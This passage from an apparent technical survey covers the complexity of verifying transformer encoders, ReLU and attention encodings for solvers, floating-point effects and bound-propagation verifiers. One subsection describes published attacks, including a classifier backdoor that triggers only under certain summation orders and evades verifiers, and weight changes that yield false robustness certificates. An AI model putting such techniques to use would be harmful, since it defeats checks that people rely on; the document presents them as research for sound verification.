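Fixed width alone does not make satisfiability decidable. Suppose a position embedding has a single bit, which is 1 at position $n$ if a certain Turing machine halts within $n$ steps and 0 otherwise. A computer can find this bit for any given position by running the machine for $n$ steps. An encoder that accepts whenever the bit at its last position is 1 accepts some string exactly when the machine halts, so satisfiability is undecidable even with one-bit numbers. The periodicity assumption excludes such embeddings, but it also excludes the original sines and cosines, which in exact arithmetic repeat only if their angles are rational multiples of $\pi$.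 Yang, Chiang and Angluin, in *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages* (2023), impose this restriction on the angles and acknowledge that it does not quite match the standard definition.

Sälzer and colleagues also prove that satisfiability over fixed-width arithmetic can be NEXPTIME-hard. The hardness comes from a puzzle about a triangle with a prescribed number of rows $N$, written in binary. $N$ can be exponential in its number of digits, and the rows can record $N$ steps of a Turing machine. An encoder that checks such a triangle needs numbers with only a few times as many bits as $N$, so a fixed width polynomial in the size of the puzzle is enough.

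The upper and lower bounds match less closely than they seem to, because they depend on how one measures the size of an encoder. In the small-word bound, the size includes the bit width and the period. A tiling checker without masks needs a position embedding with an exponentially long period. With a short period, the tiles would fall into a few groups of identical vectors, and the encoder could not determine which tile belongs where. Such an encoder is exponentially large if its size includes the period. If we instead count only the bits needed to describe the embedding, the encoder is small, but the argument above then gives a doubly exponential length bound instead of an exponential one.

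### Encoders that count much further

Bergsträßer and colleagues study encoders with unique hard attention, where each head copies the vector at a single position. If several positions tie for the highest score, a fixed rule picks the leftmost or the rightmost. These encoders have no position embedding and get order information from masks, which restrict a head to the positions before the current one or to those after it.

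Unique hard attention is a weak model on any single input, because it recognises only languages in AC⁰, which is TC⁰ without majority gates. It therefore cannot decide whether a string has more a's than b's, while average hard attention can, as Barceló and colleagues explain in *Logical Languages Accepted by Transformer Encoders with Hard Attention* (2023). Yet questions about all inputs to a unique hard attention model are harder than NEXPTIME.

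The main device is a counter written into the input. With two bits, an encoder can insist on the string

$$\texttt{00A\#01B\#10A\#11B\#}$$

in which the letters stand for arbitrary data. At each # sign, the encoder collects the two bits of the block that has just ended. A head then attends to the nearest earlier # sign, and a feed-forward network checks that the new number is the old one plus 1. Further checks require the first number to be all zeros and the last to be all ones. For an $N$-bit counter, the encoder's size grows only polynomially with $N$, but every accepted string has $2^N$ blocks. With 20 bits that is already 1,048,576 blocks, or about 23 million tokens.

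The second step makes the strings far longer by returning the counter to zero whenever it reaches the top. Each pass of the counter is then one row of a grid with $2^N$ columns and any number of rows. To compare a cell with the one in the same column of the previous row, a head scores every earlier # sign by the number of counter bits that agree. The score is $N$ only if all the bits agree, and if several earlier rows contain a full match, the rightmost is the most recent. The encoder can now check tilings of this grid, and each row can describe a Turing machine's tape with $2^N$ cells.

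A tape of that size can hold a binary number with roughly $2^N$ digits, and a small machine can count through all of its possible values. The shortest accepted string then has at least $2^{2^N}$ rows, because it must contain a row for each step of the machine. If $N=10$, the number has 1,024 digits and about $10^{308}$ possible values.

These encoders can check the run of any machine whose memory is exponential in the size of the puzzle, so satisfiability is EXPSPACE-hard. (Bergsträßer and colleagues call the problem non-emptiness, because an encoder is satisfiable when the set of strings it accepts is non-empty.) Deciding whether two encoders accept the same strings, as an engineer might want to do after compressing a model, is equally hard. Satisfiability is a special case of this problem, since an encoder accepts nothing exactly when it is equivalent to one that rejects everything. The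 hardness proof works even if every number is an integer with a constant number of bits.

### Translating an encoder into temporal logic

Exponential memory is also enough to solve both problems. To show this, Bergsträßer and colleagues translate the encoder into linear temporal logic (LTL), a language for describing strings by what holds at each position. Its operators include "at some earlier position" and "since". For example, an LTL formula can define the strings ab, abab, ababab and so on by requiring that the last letter is b, that every b has an a just before it, and that every a is either the first letter or has a b just before it.

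LTL suits these encoders well. Yang and colleagues proved that masked unique hard attention recognises exactly the star-free languages, which are also the languages LTL can define. A star-free language is one that a regular expression can describe using complement and intersection in place of unlimited repetition. For example, the strings in which some a's precede some b's form a star-free language, but the even-length strings of a's do not.

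The translation starts from the fact that the encoder can produce only finitely many vectors, however long its input. A head with unique hard attention copies an existing vector, and the layer then applies a fixed linear map, which adds a limited number of bits to each entry. Every number in a later layer therefore has at most polynomially many bits. Averaging would break this bound, because an average over $k$ positions can have $k$ as its denominator.

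For each layer and each possible vector $v$, the construction then produces a formula that is true at exactly those positions where the layer outputs $v$. At the bottom, this formula only lists the tokens whose embedding is $v$. For a head that looks backwards and picks the rightmost of the best positions, the formula runs through all pairs of vectors $(u,a)$ that the layer combines into $v$. It requires that, for one of these pairs:

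- the current position holds $u$;
- some earlier position holds $a$;
- every position since then has a lower score than $a$;
- no position before it has a higher score than $a$.

The final formula requires the last position to hold a vector that leads to acceptance. The whole formula is at most exponentially larger than the encoder, whereas an earlier translation by Yang and colleagues was doubly exponential. Known algorithms decide LTL satisfiability in memory polynomial in the formula's length, which here is exponential in the size of the encoder. Encoder satisfiability is therefore EXPSPACE-complete, and so is equivalence, because we can translate both encoders and compare the formulas.

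The exponential growth in this translation is sometimes unavoidable. Every satisfiable LTL formula has a satisfying string of at most exponential length, but the shortest string that a counting encoder accepts is doubly exponentially long, so an equivalent formula must be exponentially larger than the encoder. An equivalent finite automaton needs doubly exponentially many states, because if an automaton accepts any string at all, it accepts one no longer than its number of states. A verifier that first converts an encoder into an automaton can therefore run out of memory before it starts checking. In the other direction, every LTL formula has an equivalent encoder that is only polynomially larger. Because of these size differences, Bergsträßer and colleagues describe transformers as succinct.

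### Why the two bounds do not conflict

One theorem gives an exponential bound on the length of the shortest accepted string, and the other gives encoders whose shortest accepted string is doubly exponentially long. The theorems concern different encoders, and the most important difference is the mask. The proof of the exponential bound depends on every position attending to the same input, so that identical tokens with equal position embeddings keep equal vectors. With a mask, each position attends to a different part of the input, so two such tokens can end up with different vectors. The proof of the doubly exponential result uses heads that attend only to earlier positions, as in a decoder. BERT has no such mask, so this proof does not apply to it directly.

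Tie-breaking also affects the complexity bound. With a backward-looking mask and the rightmost rule, a head finds the most recent matching position, which is how the encoder compares each row with the previous one. With the leftmost rule, it finds the first match in the string, which stays the same however many rows follow. If every layer looks backwards and uses the leftmost rule, the resulting LTL formula needs only the operator "at some earlier position". Satisfiability for such formulas is NP-complete, and because the formula may be exponentially large, satisfiability for these encoders is in NEXPTIME. The same bound holds if every layer looks forwards and uses the rightmost rule.

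The models also treat position and size differently. Bergsträßer and colleagues measure an encoder's size by the length of its binary description and allow no positional information except the masks. Sälzer and colleagues allow position embeddings, and their upper bound grows with the period of those embeddings.

These papers leave several cases between the two results unsettled, including unmasked encoders whose position embedding has a short description but an exponentially long period. Bergsträßer and colleagues compare their theorem with the earlier NEXPTIME lower bound but do not discuss the upper bound. They also leave the succinctness of fixed-precision encoders with softmax or average hard attention to future work. Unique hard attention can express everything that fixed-precision softmax can, but this does not mean that softmax encoders of comparable size can hold the same enormous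 counters.

### State space models

State space models are an alternative to transformers for processing sequences. They read the tokens one after another and carry forward a vector $h_t$, which they update by a rule of the form

$$h_t=G(x_t)\,h_{t-1}+I(x_t).$$

Here $x_t$ is the current input vector, the matrix $G(x_t)$ determines how much of the old state to keep, and $I(x_t)$ is what the model adds to it. In *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models*, Alsmann and Lange (2025) study the same satisfiability problem for state space models. The table gives their results for models in which $G(x_t)$ is diagonal and can depend on the input.

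| Restriction | Transformer encoders | Diagonal state space models |
|---|---|---|
| Bits grow with the logarithm of the length | undecidable | undecidable |
| Length cap in unary | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Length cap in binary | NEXPTIME-complete | PSPACE-hard, in NEXPTIME |
| Fixed width, any length | in NEXPTIME (no mask, periodic positions); EXPSPACE-complete (masks, unique hard attention) | PSPACE-complete |

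PSPACE is the class of problems that can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory. The PSPACE result assumes that the bit width is constant or written in unary. If it is written in binary, the best known upper bound is EXPSPACE, and the exact complexity is open. When numbers have fixed width and $G$ is the same matrix at every step, Alsmann and Lange prove only NP-hardness.

A fixed-width state space model is easier to analyse because its vectors $h_t$ contain everything it retains about the past. With one layer, four coordinates and 8 bits per number, there are $2^{32}$, or about 4.3 billion, possible states. A shortest accepted string never visits the same state twice, so it has at most about that many tokens. A search can extend a string one token at a time and store only the current state, which takes very little memory. *On the Expressiveness of State Space Models via Temporal Logics*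 (Alsmann, Noori and Lange, 2026) also shows that such models recognise only regular languages, the languages of finite automata.

In a masked transformer, a later position can attend directly to any earlier one. An algorithm that reads the string from left to right must therefore keep a record of which vectors have occurred and in what order. There can be exponentially many vectors, so this record alone can take exponential memory.

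### Worst cases and trained encoders

The worst cases behind the EXPSPACE result are encoders that theorists built to hold long counters. It is unclear whether a task such as spam filtering requires a 1,024-bit counter. Bergsträßer and colleagues describe mixed evidence on whether training can produce such succinct encoders. Kolaitis and Sengupta call linking formal results to trained models a central challenge for the field.

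A real context window also excludes the longest counterexamples, since an input with 512 positions cannot contain $10^{308}$ rows. The remaining difficulty is that the capped problem is NP-hard, which doesn't depend on large counters. The encoder that checked logical formulas needed only one averaging head and some feed-forward networks, which are ordinary parts of a transformer, so excluding encoders with counters would not exclude it.

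Bergsträßer and colleagues nevertheless call for verifying transformers with symbolic methods, which represent a whole set of inputs by a formula instead of listing its members. Hardware engineers have used such methods for decades to check circuits against LTL specifications, although that problem is also intractable in the worst case. Verification has progressed for feed-forward networks, but Bergsträßer and colleagues consider transformers largely out of reach. They also propose looking for subclasses that are easier to verify because they cannot hold large counters. The encoders that look backwards and break ties to the left are one candidate, although the best upper bound for them is still NEXPTIME.

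## Why attention is hard for a solver even at fixed length

The unknowns in a local robustness question are a fixed set of real numbers, such as embedding coordinates or pixel brightnesses. A solver can answer such questions exactly for ReLU networks, though it takes very long in the worst case. For softmax attention, nobody knows an exact method that always finishes.

### ReLU networks as linear constraints

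A ReLU unit computes a linear combination $z$ of its inputs and outputs $y=\max(0,z)$. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, writes this as

$$(z\le 0\ \text{and}\ y=0)\quad\text{or}\quad(z>0\ \text{and}\ y=z).$$

Every condition here is linear. Combining one such formula per unit with the region and the negated specification gives a formula of linear real arithmetic, the theory of real numbers with addition, order and multiplication by constants. The combined formula has a solution exactly when a counterexample exists.

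The toy encoder from the first section shows how a solver proceeds. Take the input KV again, with fixed positions and first coordinates $a$ and $b$ within 0.1 of 1 and −1. The attention weights are constant, so the head is linear and the only nonlinear step is one ReLU. Its input is $z=0.88(a-b)-1$, and the encoder's final score is $z+y$. The encoder rejects only if this score is negative:

- If $z\le0$, then $a-b$ is at most 1.14. But $a-b$ is at least 1.8 in this region.
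- If $z>0$, the score is $2z$, which is positive.

Neither case has a solution, so there is no counterexample.

With $k$ ReLUs there can be $2^k$ cases. Each is a linear program, which a computer can solve in polynomial time. The problem is therefore in NP, because a procedure that guesses the right case can confirm a counterexample quickly. In practice, SMT solvers combine a search through the cases with linear programming and try to rule out many cases at once.

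The problem is also NP-hard. The earlier hardness proof for encoders used strings of T's and F's, but here the inputs are real numbers, so the clause "$x_1$ or $x_2$" becomes $1-\max(0,1-x_1-x_2)$, which is 0 if both variables are 0 and 1 if either is 1. A network can add up these values, and when the inputs are all 0 or 1, the total equals the number of clauses exactly when every clause holds.

Fractions would spoil this. The four clauses that combine $x_1$ or its negation with $x_2$ or its negation cannot all hold, yet $x_1=x_2=\tfrac12$ gives every one of them the value 1. In the proof that Bollig presents, the network therefore also computes

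$$\max(0,x-\tfrac12)+\max(0,\tfrac12-x)-\tfrac12$$

for each variable $x$. This is 0 only at $x=0$ and $x=1$, and the specification demands that it be 0. Verifying ReLU networks is therefore NP-complete. Encoders with ReLU feed-forward networks inherit the hardness, whatever their attention heads do.

### What attention adds

Now let the toy's position coordinates vary as well, with $p$ near 0 for the first token and $q$ near 1 for the second. At the last position the query is $2q$ and the keys are $-p$ and $-q$, so the scores are $-2pq$ and $-2q^2$. Working through the rest of the encoder shows that it accepts exactly when

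$$\frac{a-b}{1+e^{-2q(q-p)}}\ \ge\ 1.$$

This condition contains a product of two unknowns inside an exponential, a division, and another product between an attention weight and the values. The toy example is simple enough that the worst point is a corner of the region, so we can still find the answer by hand. The encoder accepts everything up to a radius of about 0.257, compared with 0.43 when the positions were fixed.

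A full encoder contains a few more operations:

| Operation | Where it occurs | Exact encoding | Theory needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | feed-forward networks | two linear cases | linear real arithmetic |
| Product of two unknowns | query times key, weight times value | $c=ab$ | real arithmetic with multiplication |
| Division | softmax, layer normalisation | $w=u/v$ becomes $wv=u$ with $v>0$ | real arithmetic with multiplication |
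| Square root | layer normalisation | $s^2=v$ with $s\ge0$ | real arithmetic with multiplication |
| Exponential | softmax, sigmoid, tanh | $y=e^x$ | real arithmetic with the exponential function |
| Exact GELU | feed-forward networks | an integral of the bell curve | goes beyond the theories above |

An ordinary ReLU network multiplies each unknown only by a fixed weight, whereas attention multiplies queries by keys and attention weights by values, all of which depend on the input. Linear real arithmetic cannot express such products. Alfred Tarski proved that real arithmetic remains decidable when multiplication is added, but Bollig notes that later algorithms take doubly exponential time. A search for a counterexample only has to determine whether some values exist, and John Canny showed in 1988 that polynomial memory is enough for questions of this form.

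Multiplication made the problem two sections ago undecidable because the unknowns were token counts, which are whole numbers. Real solutions are much easier to find or rule out than whole-number solutions. For instance, $x^3=y^2+5$ has no solution in whole numbers, but it has a real solution $x$ for every real $y$.

For layer normalisation, a solver can treat the standard deviation $s$ as a new unknown, with $s \ge 0$ and $s^2$ equal to the variance plus the model's small constant, and rewrite each division by $s$ as a multiplication. The resulting constraints stay within Tarski's decidable theory.

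GELU, a smooth activation that BERT uses in place of ReLU, multiplies $x$ by the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. No formula built from exponentials and ordinary algebra gives this probability. Many implementations use an approximation instead,

$$\frac{x}{2}\Bigl(1+\tanh\bigl(0.798\,(x+0.0447\,x^3)\bigr)\Bigr),$$

which needs only products and the exponential function. The two versions are slightly different functions, so an exact proof about one does not automatically hold for the other.

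The number of operations also makes attention hard for a solver. The smaller of Google's two original BERT models has 12 layers with 12 heads each, and every head uses queries of length 64. For a sentence of 20 tokens, computing the attention scores takes about 3.7 million products of two unknowns, and applying the weights to the values takes another 3.7 million. Softmax adds 57,600 exponentials. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) points out that computing exact output bounds often takes exponential time even for simpler networks. Most transformer verifiers therefore replace each operation with linear bounds, which the next section describes.

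### Tarski's exponential function problem

Tarski also asked whether real arithmetic stays decidable when the exponential function is added, a question that has been open since the 1950s. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) proves that this extended theory is decidable if and only if there is an exact verification algorithm for all networks that use ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and NLReLU, a rarer activation that computes $\ln(\max(0,x)+1)$.

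One direction follows from translating the activation functions into formulas that use the exponential function. For the sigmoid $\sigma$, the condition $y=\sigma(x)$ becomes $y\,(e^x+1)=e^x$, and tanh and NLReLU have similar translations. An algorithm that decides Tarski's theory would therefore also verify the networks.

The other direction has to express multiplication and exponentials using only addition and the four activation functions. The main step is to obtain the natural logarithm. For $x\ge1$, it is simply NLReLU applied to $x-1$. For $x$ between 0 and 1, the logarithms in the following sum cancel until only $\ln x$ remains:

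$$\sigma^{-1}(x)-2\tanh^{-1}(x)+\ln(1+x)=\ln x.$$

The inverses need no new activation functions, because $t=\sigma^{-1}(x)$ is the same condition as $x=\sigma(t)$. Products of positive numbers can then be expressed using logarithms, since $\ln a+\ln b=\ln c$ holds exactly when $c=ab$. Isac and colleagues then use a theorem of Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie to show that it is enough to handle a restricted exponential, $e^{1/(1+x^2)}$.

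(Their printed encoding of ReLU has a small flaw. It requires $y=z$ if and only if $z>0$, and $y=0$ if and only if $z\le0$, which is impossible at $z=0$. A solver that used this formula literally would miss any counterexample in which a ReLU receives exactly 0. Bollig's version avoids the problem.)

Isac and colleagues could not prove the second direction without NLReLU, so an exact verifier might exist for networks with only ReLU, sigmoid and tanh even if Tarski's theory turns out to be undecidable.

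Their paper does not cover attention, but softmax attention can serve the same purpose as NLReLU. A head with two positions that gives weight $\sigma(x)$ to the value $1+y$ and the remaining weight to the value 0 outputs $\sigma(x)(1+y)$, which equals $y$ exactly when $y=e^x$. Attention can also encode multiplication, because scores are products. If the two scores differ by $ab$ in one head and by $c$ in another, the heads compute $\sigma(ab)$ and $\sigma(c)$, which are equal exactly when $c=ab$. Exact verification of softmax encoders with real-valued embeddings is therefore at least as hard as Tarski's problem, even with two tokens. Restricting the embeddings to a small region does not obviously make verification easier, since the ratio of two small numbers can still be any real number.

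Tarski's theory may well be decidable. *Verisig* (2018), a paper on neural network controllers, notes that exact verification of sigmoid networks is decidable if Schanuel's conjecture holds. This widely believed conjecture from number theory implies, roughly, that the only algebraic relations among exponentials are those that follow from laws such as $e^{x+y}=e^xe^y$.

To decide whether the toy encoder accepts every input within radius $r$, a solver must compare $2-2r$ with $1+e^{-2(1-r)(1-2r)}$. At $r=0.25$ these numbers are 1.5 and about 1.47, so a short calculation decides it. Computing enough digits will always reveal any difference, but if the numbers are equal, no number of digits can confirm it, and the solver needs a proof. If Schanuel's conjecture is true, a search for such a proof will always succeed.

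### Answers up to a tolerance

Most of the difficulty disappears if the solver may be slightly wrong. Suppose a property is violated when the network's output reaches 0 somewhere in the input region. With a tolerance $\varepsilon$, the solver must answer correctly if the output's maximum over the region is at least 0 or below $-\varepsilon$, but may give either answer in between. It therefore never has to distinguish a maximum of exactly 0 from one slightly below. Isac and colleagues cite a proof that this problem is NP-complete for networks whose activation functions have bounded slope, including sigmoid networks, which are therefore no harder than ReLU networks in this respect.

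(Isac and colleagues phrase the tolerant question as whether the maximum reaches $-\varepsilon$. Read literally, this only moves the threshold and leaves the problem of ties at the new one. The freedom to give either answer in the band is what helps.)

A solver with a tolerance is sound only if the tolerance can cause false alarms but not false proofs. *Verisig* reformulates sigmoid verification as a "δ-decidable" problem, for which a solver either proves that no violation exists or reports that one exists once every constraint is loosened by δ. The proof is valid, but the report may be a false alarm when the property holds by a very small margin. For the toy at radius 0.257, the two sides of the acceptance condition differ by only about 0.0002, so a solver with a tolerance of 0.01 could raise a false alarm. A tolerance in the other direction would let the solver certify a model that narrowly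 violates its specification.

### The model that runs

Rounding, one reason a sound verifier can be wrong in practice (see the first section), makes a sum depend on the order of its terms. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, $2^{53}+1$ rounds to $2^{53}$, so $(2^{53}+1)-2^{53}$ gives 0, while $(2^{53}-2^{53})+1$ gives 1. Bergsträßer and colleagues note that the same effect can change a dot product in an attention head, so their results about fixed-precision encoders assume a fixed order of summation.

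Softmax computed in floating point also differs from its formula, which gives every token some weight. Implementations usually subtract the top score before computing the exponentials, and in 32-bit arithmetic $e^{-104}$ rounds to 0, so a token whose score is 104 below the top gets no weight.

Rounding can even reverse the order of two outputs. The SoftSign function, $x/(|x|+1)$, never decreases as $x$ grows. But *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 32-bit arithmetic it gives 0.9375 at $x=15$ and about 0.93749994 at a slightly larger $x$. The C standard library also leaves the exact results of functions such as the exponential to the implementation. Common file formats for neural networks don't record such details, so a verifier that reads only the model file cannot account for them.

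One response is to verify the program that runs the network instead of the formula that describes it. Manino and colleagues tested eight general software verifiers on 912 small C programs, ranging from single activation functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11% of the programs and an incorrect one on 3%. Supplying explicit code for the mathematical functions barely helped. BERT has over 100 million parameters, so this approach is far from ready for encoders of that size.

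### Attacks through rounding error

The published attacks target image classifiers without attention. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) constructed images that violated the guarantees of verified networks. Its method first changes the brightness of a test image, so the violation lies near the altered image rather than within the certified radius of the original. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) reports violations within the certified radius of unaltered test images.

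*No Soundness in the Real World* went further and hid a backdoor that activates only in certain computing environments. The researchers started with a handwritten-digit classifier that had two convolutional layers and a layer of 100 units, then added a detector neuron that sums a list of constants. Their hardest version, Order3, adds 512 ones, then $\omega$, then $-\omega$, where $\omega$ is $2^{24}$ in 32-bit arithmetic. Summed from left to right, this gives 512. But if $\omega$ comes first, every 1 added after it is lost to rounding and the total is 0. The network behaves normally unless the detector outputs 0, in which case its predictions change and its accuracy falls from 98.11% to 0.11%.

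The researchers tried three detectors of summation order in eight environments, which combined two software libraries, a CPU or a GPU, and batches of one or ten images. They also built a detector for numerical precision. They then ran eight verifiers, in ten configurations, on the first 100 test images.

| Detector | Environments in which the backdoor opened | Verifier configurations that caught it |
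|---|---|---|
| Order1 | 5 of 8 | 10 of 10 |
| Order2 | 1 of 8 | 4 of 10 |
| Order3 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 10 |
| Precision | at the targeted precision | 0 of 10 |

With Order1, changing the batch size from one to ten on the same GPU and library raised accuracy from 0.11% to 98.11%. The Order3 result is weaker evidence of practical danger because no tested environment triggered it. The researchers argue that verifiers should still catch it, since it is hard to know every order a complex system might use. They also prove that simple interval bounds are sound for the running network if its order of operations is known and fixed and the verifier uses the same order and rounding rules.

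*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) tests a formally verified certifier on networks that nobody had tampered with. The certifier, which computes in exact fractions, bounds how quickly a network's output can change. It certifies an image if the winning class leads by more than the largest change the bound allows within the radius. Because the bound is conservative, it might be expected to absorb rounding errors from floating-point execution.

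Murray found false certificates for 32-bit versions of three image classifiers, but only at radii between about $4\times10^{-8}$ and $2\times10^{-6}$. His search found no certified test image with a misclassified neighbour at the usual radii, from 0.141 to 0.3.

Murray then assumed an attacker who controls the weights. In a digit classifier, he added a bias of one million to every unit in the last hidden layer and a compensating bias to the output layer. In real arithmetic these almost cancel. But near one million, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are 0.0625 apart, so rounding errors become large relative to the signal. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images at radius 0.3. For 24 of them, he found another image within that radius that the running network classified differently. Similar changes to the other two classifiers produced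 204 and 370 false certificates.

Murray addresses this by bounding the rounding error over the whole region and requiring the winning class to lead by that much more. The resulting certifier rejects every certificate that his counterexamples refute and takes milliseconds per image. It handles fully connected ReLU networks. Its theory requires activation functions that floating-point arithmetic computes without rounding, which excludes sigmoid, tanh and the exponential in softmax.

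Jia and Rinard also suggest quantised networks, which compute with integers. Integer sums don't depend on the order of the terms, as long as they don't overflow. Quantising doesn't make exact verification easy, though. Isac and colleagues cite a proof that verifying quantised networks against specifications about individual bits is PSPACE-hard. An encoder would also need integer versions of softmax and layer normalisation, and any proof about the encoder would have to cover them.

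## How verifiers bound attention from above and below

A verifier can prove local robustness without solving the previous section's equations exactly. For each rival label, the margin is the right label's score minus the rival's. The verifier computes a lower bound on this margin, a number guaranteed to be no greater than the margin's smallest value in the region. If the bound is positive for every rival label, no input in the region can change the prediction.

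Such a proof is sound even if the lower bound is loose. But a loose bound can be negative when the smallest margin is positive, and the verifier then returns "unknown".

### Passing bounds from layer to layer

The simplest verifiers use interval arithmetic. They store a lower and an upper bound for each number and compute the next layer's intervals from these. We return to the toy encoder on the input KV and let all four coordinates vary by up to $r$. Interval arithmetic proves the property only up to about $r=0.195$, even if it bounds each attention weight as tightly as the score intervals allow. The property actually holds up to 0.257, so this verifier cannot prove it for radii between the two values.

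Intervals lose precision because they don't record which quantities vary together. In the toy example, the head's output depends on the second token's first coordinate $b$, and the encoder then combines that output with $b$. Interval arithmetic can use the lowest value of $b$ in one place and the highest in the other, even though $b$ must have the same value in both.

Linear bounds keep some of this information. For every intermediate number $y$, the verifier finds two linear functions of the input that enclose it:

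$$g^L\cdot x+d^L\ \le\ y\ \le\ g^U\cdot x+d^U.$$

Linear layers need no approximation, but a ReLU does when its input $z$ ranges between $l<0$ and $u>0$. On this interval, the line from $(l,0)$ to $(u,u)$ bounds the ReLU from above, and any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 bounds it from below.

CROWN, a widely used method from 2018, applies these lines backwards. It writes the margin as a linear function of the last layer. It then replaces each ReLU with its lower line if the coefficient in front is positive and with its upper line if the coefficient is negative. After repeating this for every layer, it has a linear lower bound $g\cdot x+d$ on the margin in terms of the input alone. The minimum of a linear function over a region of radius $\varepsilon$ around $x_0$ has a formula,

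$$g\cdot x_0+d-\varepsilon\,\lVert g\rVert_q,\qquad \tfrac1p+\tfrac1q=1,$$

where $p$ says how the specification measures distance. For example, let the bound be $3x_1-2x_2+1$, with $x_0=(1,1)$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$. The value at the centre is 2. If each coordinate can move by 0.1 independently ($p=\infty$), the minimum is $2-0.1\,(3+2)=1.5$. If the Euclidean distance is at most 0.1 ($p=2$), it is $2-0.1\sqrt{13}\approx1.64$.

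The choice of lower line for a ReLU can determine whether verification succeeds. Suppose the margin is $\max(0,x)-x/2$ with $x$ between −1 and 1. Its true minimum is 0. A lower line with slope 0 or slope 1 gives the bound −0.5, but a line with slope ½ gives 0. An extension called α-CROWN searches for good slopes, which takes longer.

### Planes above and below a product

Attention multiplies unknowns by each other, so it needs planes instead of lines. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, derived them for the first transformer verifier. If $x$ lies in $[l_x,u_x]$ and $y$ in $[l_y,u_y]$, then

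$$l_y x+l_x y-l_xl_y\ \le\ xy\ \le\ u_y x+l_x y-l_xu_y.$$

Subtracting shows why. The product exceeds the lower plane by $(x-l_x)(y-l_y)$ and falls short of the upper plane by $(x-l_x)(u_y-y)$, and neither expression can be negative. Each gap is at most

$$(u_x-l_x)(u_y-l_y),$$

the product of the widths of the two ranges, and averages a quarter of that. Shi and colleagues prove that no other plane has a smaller average gap. Some planes do have a smaller worst case. A second lower plane touches the product at the opposite corner, and the mean of the two lower planes has the same average gap but only half the maximum.

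These gaps add up inside a single attention score. Suppose each coordinate of the query and the key has a range of width 0.5, and the vectors have length 64. Each of the 64 products can then be off by 0.25, so their sum can be off by 16, or by 2 after the division by $\sqrt{64}$. The exponential in softmax turns an error of 2 into a factor of about 7.4. If the ranges were half as wide, the error would be 0.5 and the factor about 1.6.

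Shi and colleagues bound softmax one operation at a time. The exponential is convex, so the chord between the ends of its input range lies above it and any tangent lies below it. The verifier adds the bounds for all the exponentials, bounds the reciprocal of the sum in the same way, and uses the product planes again for the final multiplication. The tangent must stay positive over the whole input range, because otherwise the bounds on the sum could include zero and its reciprocal would have no finite bound. For a score between 0 and 3, the tangent at the midpoint falls to about −2.2 at the left end, so the verifier moves the tangent point to the left until the line stays positive.

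### Forwards through attention, backwards elsewhere

Each output position of an attention layer depends on every input position, so a fully backward pass through $m$ sequential operations on $n$ tokens has to compute on the order of $m^2n^2$ matrices of coefficients. Shi and colleagues instead go forwards through attention, bounding each score, weight and output directly by linear functions of the few word embeddings that the specification allows to change. When a backward pass from a later layer reaches an attention layer, it substitutes these stored bounds and stops. This reduces the number of matrices by a factor of $n$.

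Using only forward bounds would be faster but looser. Suppose a number $h$ is known only to lie in an interval of length 1, and the next layers compute $y_1=h$, $y_2=h$ and $y_1-y_2$. A forward pass subtracts the upper bound on $y_2$ from the lower bound on $y_1$, which gives a lower bound of $-1$ on $y_1-y_2$, although the true value is 0. In a backward pass, the coefficients of $h$ cancel, so the bound is exact.

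On small one-word tests with Yelp reviews, the forward method certified an average Euclidean radius of 0.599 in 12 seconds. The backward method reached 0.947 but took 140 seconds, and combining the two reached 0.946 in 26 seconds.

The main experiments used encoders with up to three layers and four heads per layer, trained from scratch to label Yelp reviews or movie reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) as positive or negative. The region surrounded the embedding of one word. Shi and colleagues tried every word position in ten correctly classified sentences and averaged the results. The table gives Euclidean radii. The last column shows the distance to the nearest real word that changed the label, so the true radius cannot exceed that distance.

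| Data and layers | Accuracy | Interval bounds | Linear bounds | Nearest label-changing word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, 1 | 91.5% | 0.00031 | 0.483 | 1.005 |
| Yelp, 2 | 91.5% | $2.2\times10^{-7}$ | 0.149 | 1.103 |
| Yelp, 3 | 91.6% | $7.1\times10^{-10}$ | 0.072 | 1.090 |
| SST, 1 | 83.2% | 0.00027 | 0.454 | 0.658 |
| SST, 2 | 83.5% | $3.8\times10^{-7}$ | 0.315 | 0.628 |
| SST, 3 | 83.9% | $6.7\times10^{-10}$ | 0.173 | 0.590 |

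The certified radius shrinks quickly with depth, while the distance to a label-changing word barely changes. This suggests that the deeper models are about as robust as the shallow ones and the bounds have become looser, although the deeper models might have nearby label-changing points that don't correspond to any word. We would expect the bounds to loosen with depth because each layer receives ranges that are already too wide. The gap between the upper and lower bounds on a product grows with the product of the two ranges' widths, so doubling both widths quadruples the gap.

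Layer normalisation makes this worse. To bound the standard deviation from below, the verifier needs a lower bound on squared deviations from the mean, and a linear lower bound on a square is 0 whenever the deviation could have either sign. The lower bound on the standard deviation can then become very small, and dividing by it makes the output range very large. Shi and colleagues removed this division from their models. In a one-layer Yelp encoder with standard normalisation, the certified radius was 0.13% of the distance to the nearest label-changing word, compared with 48% without the division. Accuracy was nearly the same (91.7% and 91.5%). Shi and colleagues left out pretrained models such as BERT because no technique at the time could bound them tightly.

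They also used the radii to explain predictions, assuming that a word matters more if the verifier can certify only a small change to it. On 100 SST sentences, the words this method ranked most important were further from neutral sentiment than those chosen by gradients (0.57 against 0.47, where 2 is the maximum). For the words ranked least important, the scores were 0.01 and 0.40. But a small certified radius can also come from a loose bound, so the ranking is not guaranteed to be correct.

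### Zonotopes and weights that sum to one

A zonotope is another way to record that quantities move together. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) describes it as a centre plus a set of directions, each multiplied by any number between −1 and 1. The same direction can change several coordinates at once. If $x=1+0.1e$ and $y=1-0.1e$, with $e$ between −1 and 1, then $x+y$ is exactly 2, whereas interval arithmetic would give a range from 1.8 to 2.2.

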